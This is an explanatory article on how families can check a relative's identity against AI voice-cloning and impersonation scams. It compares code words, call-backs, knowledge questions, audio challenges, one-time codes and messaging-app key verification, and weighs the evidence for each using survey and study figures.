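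A stricter rule, which doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious, is to call a relative's saved number before sending them any unexpected payment. Tom would have to do this even when he is certain he has just spoken to Nina. She may find the calls irritating, particularly over small sums, so the family might set an amount below which no call is needed. Scammers could then ask for slightly less, but the limit would still reduce how much the family could lose.

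### Giving the secret away

An impostor posing as Nina can try to get the code word by asking Tom for it first. "Before I say anything, Tom, what's our code word? I need to know it's really you" sounds like sensible caution, but if Tom answers, the impostor can use the word to convince him or call his mother with it. A fixed rule that whoever brings the emergency or the request must supply the word protects Tom from this. The rule doesn't prove to Nina that she has reached Tom when she calls him, but she usually doesn't need proof if she dialled his saved number.

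Relatives can verify each other with a two-part code. Ben Guarino, then an editor at Scientific American, and his brother linked their phones to an authenticator app, which shows both the same six-digit number and changes it regularly. One brother asks, "Hey, buddy, what's your number?" The other reads out the first three digits, and the one who asked replies with the last three. An impostor who guesses three digits has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, and someone who overhears the exchange can't reuse the number the next day.

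This method has drawbacks too. Both brothers need the app, and one who has really lost his phone can't answer. A determined impostor could also call both brothers at once, pose to each as the other and pass the digits between them. *CallShield* (2026) proposes a cryptographic alternative in which phones check each other during the call, using secret keys that relatives have shared beforehand.

An ordinary code word becomes less secure each time somebody says it. Nina may have to say it in a crowded waiting room, or someone may reveal it by mistake. When another Scientific American editor proposed a secret question and answer to her family, a relative immediately posted the answer in the group chat, and they had to choose again. The National Cybersecurity Alliance recommends changing the word after even an accidental hint online. A family should also replace it after using it in a real emergency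 or saying it to a suspicious caller.

Each time a family replaces its code word, everyone has to learn the new one, preferably in person, remember it, and stop accepting the old one. A grandmother who missed the change could reject her grandson and accept an impostor who had learned the old word. Separate words for different relatives limit the damage from a leak, but they are harder to keep track of.

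### Answers in posts and stolen messages

Public information makes many personal questions useless. Bonneau and colleagues list birth registers, social media profiles and school yearbooks among the sources an attacker could search. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports in *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026) that about half of 1,696 American adults surveyed took online quizzes or surveys or downloaded free apps on social media. It warns that people's responses can match their answers to security questions. A quiz about someone's first pet could also help an impostor answer a family question.

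The blind woman whose family adopted code words had already memorised false answers to official security questions, because the true ones might be in obituaries or public databases. This can work if the false answers are unusual, but Bonneau and colleagues found that false answers made Google accounts easier to break into overall, because many people had picked the same ones. A family could agree that the answer to "What was our first dog called?" is "Tuesday's umbrella", but that would be another code word to remember.

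Private messages can also expose a code word. *AI Voice Cloning*, a guide from the security company Trend Micro, warns families never to write the word in messages or emails, in case a criminal gets into the account. The National Cybersecurity Alliance allows people to share it through an encrypted channel and store it in an encrypted password manager. Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message on its way to the recipient, but it doesn't stop a criminal who has taken over the recipient's account or unlocked phone. Agreeing on the word face to face is safer, although relatives on different continents may have to wait a long time to meet. A voice call to a saved number is a reasonable compromise, since it leaves no text for someone to search later.

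A thief with stolen messages can also answer many questions that test what a relative knows, and relatives who rarely meet share few memories that they haven't written about. If Tom and Nina's whole relationship had been five years of texting, a thief with their messages could know nearly everything Tom might ask about.

In-jokes pose a similar problem. Germain's experts recommend them because they are easy to remember, and one Scientific American editor's family took its code word from a funny story about her father's childhood. But families also tell funny stories at weddings and post them on birthdays. Relatives would have to consider who else has heard a story before using it, and they may not remember.

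### Testing a relative who sounds distressed

Asking a crying daughter for a password feels cruel, and a parent may fear that she'll remember the question long after the emergency. The Ferrari executive could apologise and present his question as routine, but that is easier with a chief executive than with a child who says she is bleeding.

Families can make asking for the code word less insulting by agreeing that everyone will ask and nobody will take offence. They can also agree that anyone who calls with an emergency will say the word without being asked. Then a parent doesn't have to challenge anyone, and has a reason to call back if the caller doesn't say it. But a real daughter in shock may well forget the word, so her parents have to be willing to hang up on her. "I'll ring you straight back" is probably the gentlest option, because it doesn't accuse her and she loses only a minute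 if she can still answer her phone.

Many people don't consult anyone. In CommBank's *Spotting a scam is only half the battle, new research reveals*, only 4.7% of scam victims aged 65 or over had talked to anybody before they discovered the fraud. About half of the people who hadn't asked for help (51%) believed they could deal with it alone. In another survey, CommBank's *A simple conversation could help stop a scam, new CBA research says* (2026), 34% of victims who never spoke to anyone gave embarrassment as a reason, and 33% hadn't thought it necessary.

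These surveys cover scams in general, and they leave out people who kept their money because they checked with someone, such as a man who calls his daughter and learns that she is fine. The 4.7% suggests that most older victims consulted no one before losing their money, but it doesn't show how often older people consult someone or how well consulting works.

### Calling back the impostor

A call-back fails if the criminal controls the channel. Trend Micro describes criminals who first hijack a social media account and then phone the owner's family in a cloned voice. A relative who calls back through that account to check reaches the criminal again, and the voice seems to come from a confirmed source. Trend Micro recommends calling the number saved in the phone's contacts or using a different app.

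Calling back on a saved number usually solves the problem if the family keeps its numbers up to date. Relatives who contact each other through only one app would need to exchange another contact method in advance. The number must also have been saved before the suspicious message arrived. An impostor who texts "Hi Mum, I've broken my phone, this is my new number" is trying to get their own number saved under the child's name.

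A mother who receives that text should call the old number. If her son answers, she knows the text was false. If nobody answers, she has learned very little, because a broken phone doesn't ring and a son at work may not pick up. She then needs to try another relative, a different app or a knowledge question. A thief who has stolen the son's phone could answer her call, so for a large sum she might also ask for the code word during the call-back. Combining the checks takes longer, and her real son could forget the word.

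### Whether anyone has tested code words

No published trial appears to measure how much protection a code word gives. Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* favoured code words after a staged scam, but the researchers did not test code words. Evidence from security questions, focus groups and single cases can help a family choose a sensible word, but it can't show how many scams the word would stop.

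A useful trial would assign families at random to agree on a code word, adopt a call-back rule or receive only a general warning. Months later, researchers would stage calls in the cloned voices of relatives who had given permission. The delay is important because a family will probably remember to use a code word it chose the day before. The families would have to consent to some deception, ideally long enough before the calls that they no longer expected one.

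Such a trial would need many more than the seven staged calls made so far with familiar voices. If 20% of families given only a warning agreed to pay, compared with 10% of those who also had a code word, researchers would need about 200 families in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to stage some calls from real relatives to find out how often families with a code word turned them away.

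## Verifying identity when imitation is nearly perfect

Suppose voice clones become so good that Tom can't tell his sister Nina from a copy, and a language model can text him exactly as she would. He could no longer identify her by the sound of a call or the style of a message. He could still test what the other party knew, or check whether he had reached Nina's own phone. Better software weakens these checks too, but mostly when a criminal has also stolen something.

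### What a model can learn and what a criminal has to steal

| Cue | What an impostor needs | What a better model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sound of the voice | A short recording | A closer copy from less speech |
| Idiolect | Samples of the person's writing | A closer copy from fewer samples |
| Public facts | A search engine | Faster searches, worked smoothly into the conversation |
| Private facts in messages | Access to an account or device | Quick recall of the relevant message |
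| Secrets never written down | Someone who reveals them | Better guesses and more persuasive ways to ask |
| A saved phone number or a key | Control of the phone, number or key | Little, except help with stealing it |

Sound will probably be the first cue to stop being useful for detecting impersonation. Sun and colleagues trace the flaws of current voice clones, such as slipping accents, to their training data and methods, and developers can improve both. A clone still can't copy what its recordings lack, such as how a person sounds just after waking up, but the listener would have to notice the difference and not blame the phone line.

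An imitation of somebody's writing also improves with more samples. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the model with memory had a pass rate of 25% when trained on 500 of a person's replies, 35% with 4,000, and 44% with the full set. A larger model might need fewer samples. Nina's public posts could easily supply 500 sentences, but she may write differently to her brother, so an impersonator would probably still need stolen messages to closely imitate her texts to Tom.

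A criminal, however skilled at imitation, still has to take a phone, hijack an account or trick its owner to get those messages. But a single theft supplies both the private facts and the writing samples, so two of Tom's cues fail together. Better models can also help with the theft. Shi and colleagues point to research on language models that make phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to obtain passwords and other secrets, more effective.

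A stolen archive won't contain a secret that Tom and Nina never wrote down, but a model may still guess it. Questions about Nina's tastes are especially vulnerable, because a model with years of her messages could predict that she would choose the mountains over the beach. Her personality gives few clues to what she spilled on the sofa, because the spill was an accident. Tom should therefore ask about a chance event that could have happened in many different ways.

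When Tom dials Nina's number, a criminal who can imitate her perfectly still can't answer without taking her phone, setting up call forwarding, or persuading her phone company to move her number to a new SIM card. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for federal agencies' online services, advises organisations to check for a recent SIM change before they send a code to a phone, but Tom has no easy way to check. Imitation can also help a criminal get the number moved, since the phone company has to decide whether the caller is really Nina.

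### How much a passed check proves

Tom can compare these checks by their likelihood ratios. Multiplying a check's ratio by the odds before it gives the odds afterwards:

odds after passing = odds before × (chance that the real person passes ÷ chance that an impostor passes)

Suppose Tom gets an odd message and thinks it is equally likely to come from Nina or an impostor. He chats with the sender for three minutes and feels convinced that it is Nina. In IMPersona, where people chatted with either an acquaintance or an AI imitation of one, judges accepted the real person 70.53% of the time and the best imitation 44.44% of the time. Tom's conviction therefore multiplies the odds that the sender is Nina by 0.7053/0.4444, or about 1.6, which raises the probability from 50% to about 61%. Given the sample size, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.0, which would put the probability between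 56% and 67%.

Suppose Tom asks for a code word instead, and that 90% of real relatives remember it and 1% of impostors know it. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured how often relatives remember their code words. A correct answer is then 90 times as likely to come from a real relative as from an impostor, which raises the probability that the person is really his relative from 50% to about 99%.

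| Check, starting from even odds | Real person passes | Impostor passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of a genuine person after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, against GPT-4o | 70.5% | 5.4% | 13 | 93% | 24% |
| Chat, against the best imitation | 70.5% | 44.4% | 1.6 | 61% | 35% |
| Chat, against a perfect copy (hypothetical) | 70.5% | 70.5% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
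| Code word (invented figures) | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99% | 9% |
| Code word that half of impostors have stolen (invented figures) | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 64% | 17% |

Judges recognise the real person equally often in all three chat rows, but their acceptance becomes weaker evidence of identity as the imitation improves. The code word is just as reliable against a better imitation, but less reliable if impostors steal it. If half of all impostors know the word, it is hardly better evidence than a three-minute chat.

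A failed code word is weaker evidence than it looks. With the invented figures, 10% of real relatives and 99% of impostors fail, so a failure multiplies the odds that the caller is Nina by 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. If the odds were even before the test, the chance that the caller is Nina falls to 9%. But if Tom had no particular reason for doubt and put the odds at 99 to 1 in her favour, a failure would only lower them to about 10 to 1, and the caller would probably still be his sister, who had forgotten the word. In either case, he should call her back before sending money.

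The starting odds matter just as much when the caller gets the word right. If the caller asks for gift cards and secrecy, Tom might reasonably start at 99 to 1 against it being Nina. The correct word would then raise the chance that it is Nina to only about 48%.

Tom can multiply the ratios of several checks if an impostor who passes one is no more likely to pass the others. A convincing chat followed by a correct code word gives 1.6 × 90, or about 143, and a probability of 99.3%, so the chat adds little. A code word and a call-back should be a stronger pair, unless Nina keeps the word in a note on her phone, because then a thief who has the phone unlocked can pass both.

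### Asking a caller to whisper

The person who answers the phone can try to expose a fake voice by asking the caller to whisper or talk through a cupped hand. Voice-conversion software learns mainly from ordinary speech, so it may fail at these tasks. Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) tested 20 such tasks in *PITCH*. They recorded 18,600 clips of 100 people and used a converter called FreeVC to turn each person's clips into the voices of the other 99, which produced about 1.6 million fakes.

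Software then rated how damaged each clip was, based on whether the speaker had done the task, how many of the scripted words had survived and how natural the clip sounded. On ordinary speech, the software would rate a random fake as more damaged than a random genuine clip 56% of the time, barely better than chance. For the ten best tasks, the average was 88.7%. Cupping a hand over the mouth and saying foreign words both reached 97%, and whispering reached 92%. Clapping while speaking did not help, at 51%.

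The researchers also chose a smaller set of hard clips, half of them fake, and asked people to judge them. Listeners gave an answer for each clip, saw how the software had classified it, and could then change their answer.

| What the speaker was doing | Listeners' accuracy alone | After seeing the software's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking normally | 52% | 67% |
| Saying foreign words | 59% | 71% |
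| Whispering | 70% | 78% |
| Cupping a hand over the mouth | 85% | 91% |
| Talking over a song with lyrics | 90% | 91% |

Across normal speech and the ten tasks, listeners were right 72.6% of the time alone and 79.4% with the software's help. When they were wrong and the software was right, they changed their answer only 45% of the time. Letting the software overrule less confident listeners raised accuracy to 84.5%, but the software alone reached 87.7%. Mittal and colleagues still prefer to leave people in control, because nobody can undo hanging up on a genuine caller.

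One result suggests that the tasks don't fully explain the success in detecting fakes. Listeners and software together reached 88% on normal speech and 82% on whispering, even though the software could barely detect fakes of normal speech in the full collection. The way the researchers selected the smaller set may have made some of its fakes easier for software to catch.

Genuine callers can fail the tasks too. Reviewers who checked a sample of the original recordings judged that speakers had followed the instructions in about 86% of them, but in only 43% of those that involved speaking while holding one's nose. A caller who claims to be in an ambulance can also plausibly refuse to sing.

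The tasks may also stop working. An earlier team had proposed nine, but six did poorly against FreeVC, a newer converter than that team had used. Mittal and colleagues argue that some task will always defeat the software because it doesn't simulate the physics of a human throat, but a model can learn to imitate a sound without doing that. They themselves attribute the converter's trouble with high voices to a lack of such voices in its training data, which a developer could add. FreeVC dates from 2023, and the researchers did not test commercial services such as ElevenLabs. Someone who memorises "ask them to whisper" could soon be relying on an outdated trick, like the people in IMPersona who typed old commands to expose a chatbot.

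These tasks are meant for call centres, whose staff have never met the caller. They only reveal whether software is changing the voice, so they don't catch a human mimic or the stranger who takes over a kidnapping call in his own voice, both of whom can whisper normally. Mittal and colleagues note that relatives can often protect themselves by calling back or asking personal questions.

### Passing the question to the real Nina

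An impostor who can't answer a personal question may be able to get the answer from the person they are impersonating. Suppose a criminal opens two chats, posing as Nina to Tom and as Tom to Nina. Tom asks what Nina spilled on his sofa. The criminal forwards the question to Nina, who replies "that horrible cherry stuff", and then forwards her reply to Tom. Tom gets a correct answer in Nina's own style because she wrote it.

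Security engineers call this a relay attack, or a man-in-the-middle attack. It works against code words and questions about shared history, however private. The criminal needs a plausible account or number for each chat, and Nina has to reply while Tom is waiting. Relaying the messages by hand is awkward, but a language model could run both chats at once and change only the parts about money. On the phone, the criminal would need live clones of both voices.

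Tom can make a relay harder by mentioning the request for money in his question: "Before I send the £300, what did you spill on my sofa?" If the criminal forwards that to Nina unchanged, she will ask what £300 Tom means. Software could easily cut the first half of the sentence, though. Calling Nina's saved number is much safer because it takes Tom out of the chat that the criminal controls.

Websites face the same attack when a fake login page collects a customer's code and immediately enters it on the real page, so NIST doesn't count any code that a person types in as resistant to phishing. It reserves that label for cryptographic methods, such as those in which the user's device signs a response that includes details of the connection. If a criminal passes the response to another connection, the real site rejects it because the details don't match.

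### One-time codes from a shared key

The authenticator app that two brothers use to check each other's identity relies on a long secret key stored on both phones. Each phone combines the key with the current time and shortens the result to six digits:

code = six digits taken from F(key, time)

Two phones with the same key and the same time calculate the same code. The function they use is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so someone who overhears the code can't work back to the key or predict the next code. NIST requires codes based on a clock to change at least every two minutes. A single guess at a six-digit code has a one in a million chance of being right.

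Unlike a code word, the number doesn't need to be memorable, which helps the brothers because secrets that are easy to remember tend to be easy to guess. But it doesn't protect them against a relay, since a criminal can pass on a fresh code within seconds. A thief who unlocks one brother's phone can also read the codes as easily as its owner can.

People can also verify each other's identity with codes on paper. NIST accepts printed lists of random codes if each code works only once. A grandmother without a smartphone could keep such a list in a drawer, give her grandson a copy and cross off each code he uses. He would need to carry his copy in case of an emergency, but keep it apart from his phone so that a thief wouldn't get both.

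### Keys in messaging apps

Signal, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage can automatically check which device they are communicating with. For example, Nina's phone creates two linked keys. The private key stays on her phone, and the app's server gives the public key to her contacts, including Tom. Tom's phone uses the public key to confirm that it is communicating with a device that holds the private key.

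The weak point is the delivery of the public key. If a criminal gets the server to send Tom a false key under Nina's name, his phone will accept the criminal's device as hers. Tom and Nina can rule this out by meeting and scanning a code on each other's screens, or by comparing a long number. After that, the app can warn Tom if Nina's key changes.

Once they have done this, even a flawless imitation of Nina from a new number or a lookalike account won't match her verified contact. But Nina's key will also change when she replaces her phone or reinstalls the app, so most warnings have an innocent cause, and people will probably learn to ignore them. Some apps show the warning only if the user has switched it on. Tom would need to check with her after every change, ideally in person.

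A verified key identifies a device, so a thief with Nina's unlocked phone can send messages that pass the check. In the Hong Kong case where a son lost over HK$10 million, the criminal used the father's real WhatsApp account. A warning that the key had changed might have helped if the criminal had registered the account on a different phone, but not if the criminal had used the father's own phone.

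### Two words read aloud

Some encrypted calling apps let people check for an eavesdropper without meeting. Under a protocol called ZRTP, two phones agree on a fresh key at the start of a call, and both display a short string calculated from it, such as two words. The callers read the words to each other to check that they match. If an eavesdropper sits between the phones, each phone has really agreed on a separate key with the eavesdropper, and the chance that the two-word strings still match is one in 65,536.

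The mathematics is sound, but the check also relies on Tom recognising Nina's voice as she reads, and voice cloning has made that less reliable. An eavesdropper knows which words are on Tom's screen, because they come from the key that the eavesdropper agreed with his phone. If the eavesdropper can also clone Nina's voice, the clone only has to say a word or two, which is far easier than holding a conversation.

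Comparing the words also doesn't help Tom detect an impostor who calls him directly. Nobody is between the two phones, so the words match and the call is private, even though the caller is an impostor. Tom and Nina would need to verify their keys in person for the app to identify who is at the other end.

All key-based checks assume that nobody can calculate a private key or forge its output. The newer US post-quantum standards are designed to preserve that assumption even against quantum computers. Someone impersonating a family member is much more likely to use an unlocked phone than to break the cryptography. A code word agreed and spoken in person doesn't depend on cryptography.

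### What agencies and banks accept

NIST no longer accepts voices for logging in. Its guidelines state that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used". But they still list voiceprints among the characteristics that software may compare with official records at enrolment, when someone first proves who they are. The two rules are hard to reconcile, because a criminal could use a voice clone at enrolment too.

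NIST also bars services from verifying applicants' identity by asking what they know, though they may still use such questions to look for signs of fraud. Tom's question about the sofa can still help, because he can ask about last weekend. Government services deal with millions of strangers and have to ask about facts already on file somewhere.

NIST still allows codes sent by text message or phone call, but they are the only method it classes as "restricted". A service that relies on them has to offer an alternative, warn users about the risks and plan for when the method is no longer acceptable. NIST has stopped accepting login prompts that people only have to approve, even if the prompt asks them to compare two codes first. Attackers had sent so many requests that some people approved one just to make them stop, and a frightened parent on the phone is under much more pressure to give in.

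Banks differ on whether to use voice authentication. Piedmont Advantage Credit Union, an American lender, told customers in *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!* that it would recognise them by voice from early 2026, so they would no longer have to answer security questions or give a password. It presented the change as a security improvement, but voice is the only kind of biometric that NIST rules out for logging in.

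Amazon ended support for its own voice recognition service for call centres on 20 May 2026. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that Amazon pointed customers to another supplier, and quotes a consultant who blamed Amazon's lack of knowledge and investment. The decision therefore doesn't show that Amazon judged the technology unsafe.

In Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (2026), Italian banks explained in October how they try to stop fraudsters from using cloned voices to get into accounts. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) warns that a fraudster may now sound like a familiar customer and type at an ordinary pace. Banks that look for unusual typing would then lose that clue too.

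Even a perfect check of the customer's identity wouldn't have prevented the Fideuram fraud, because the order really came from the bank's chairman, who, according to Reuters, believed the request. To stop payments like this, a bank has to question the payment itself, for instance by delaying a large transfer to a new foreign account.

### A human who isn't Nina

Some researchers hope to limit AI fraud with "proof of personhood", a credential that shows its holder is a real human without revealing which one. That could help a website keep out thousands of automated accounts. It wouldn't help Tom much, because a human criminal could legitimately obtain a credential, show it to Tom and then claim to be Nina. He could also let a language model write all his messages.

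A test for humanity can also reject the right person, such as Nina if she loses her voice after an operation and calls with synthetic speech. Tom needs to know whether the caller is Nina, and proof of personhood can only show that the caller is human.

Oommen and Sharma describe the code words that one blind woman's family adopted as an informal way to verify "humanness". A code word is more useful than that because it verifies identity. It would expose a human stranger just as well as a machine, and Nina could prove who she is whether she typed it, said it or had software read it aloud.

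### Threats, lost phones and people who can't take the test

Every check has some impostors who can pass it and some genuine people who can't.

| Method | Who can still get through | Why the real person might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Listening or reading for style | Anyone with a good enough imitation | A cold, a bad line, or help from a chatbot |
| Knowledge question | Someone with the person's messages, or a relay | Forgetting |
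| Code word | Someone who has overheard or found it, or a relay | Forgetting |
| Call-back to a saved number | Someone who controls the phone or number | A flat battery or broken phone |
| Live audio challenge | A human impostor, or newer software | Inability or refusal to do the task |
| One-time code | Someone with the unlocked phone, or a relay | A lost phone |
| Verified contact key | Someone with the unlocked phone | A new phone |

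None of these methods protects against coercion. If someone threatens Nina and makes her call Tom, she will sound like herself, know the code word and answer her own phone if he calls back. The family could agree on a second word that means "I'm in danger", but Nina would have to remember it while terrified, and Tom would have to recognise it.

Replacing a lost phone creates another opening for fraud. Nina has to convince Tom that her new key or number is genuine, and an impostor can make the same claim. If Tom accepts the new number because the voice sounds right, the old key no longer protects him. Websites often give users a few single-use recovery codes to store away from their devices. Tom and Nina could agree on similar codes in advance, or wait until they meet to confirm the new key or number.

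Stricter checks also shut out some of the people they are meant to protect. One blind woman told Oommen and Sharma that she had to leave a government login page to fetch an emailed code. When she returned, the page had reset and sent another code, so she kept "going in a loop". The paper also cites a survey of 325 blind and low-vision people in 12 countries, who rated fingerprints as the most accessible way to unlock a device. A key unlocked by fingerprint might therefore suit many of them better than a code they have to copy.

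People who can't use a website often fall back on the telephone, which makes it hard to abandon. In early 2025, the US Social Security Administration announced that it would stop verifying people by phone for many services. Oommen and Sharma report that the agency partly reversed the decision after protests from disability advocates and others. Voice recognition doesn't work for every customer either, as the Financial Ombudsman Service noted in a decision about the British bank Halifax.

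The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026) describes an older New Zealander, identified as Georgia, who rang her bank in August 2025 to discuss her statements. She couldn't answer its security questions, lost access to online banking, and said the experience made her feel like a scammer. The bank had done nothing wrong, but a grandmother who has had that experience may be reluctant to test her own grandson in a similar way.

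Relatives may also refuse to verify their identity. Nina might find the authenticator app absurd, never get round to verifying her key, or snap at Tom when he asks for the code word. An impostor can imitate both her voice and her irritation, so Tom should treat a refusal like a wrong answer and call her on the number he already has.
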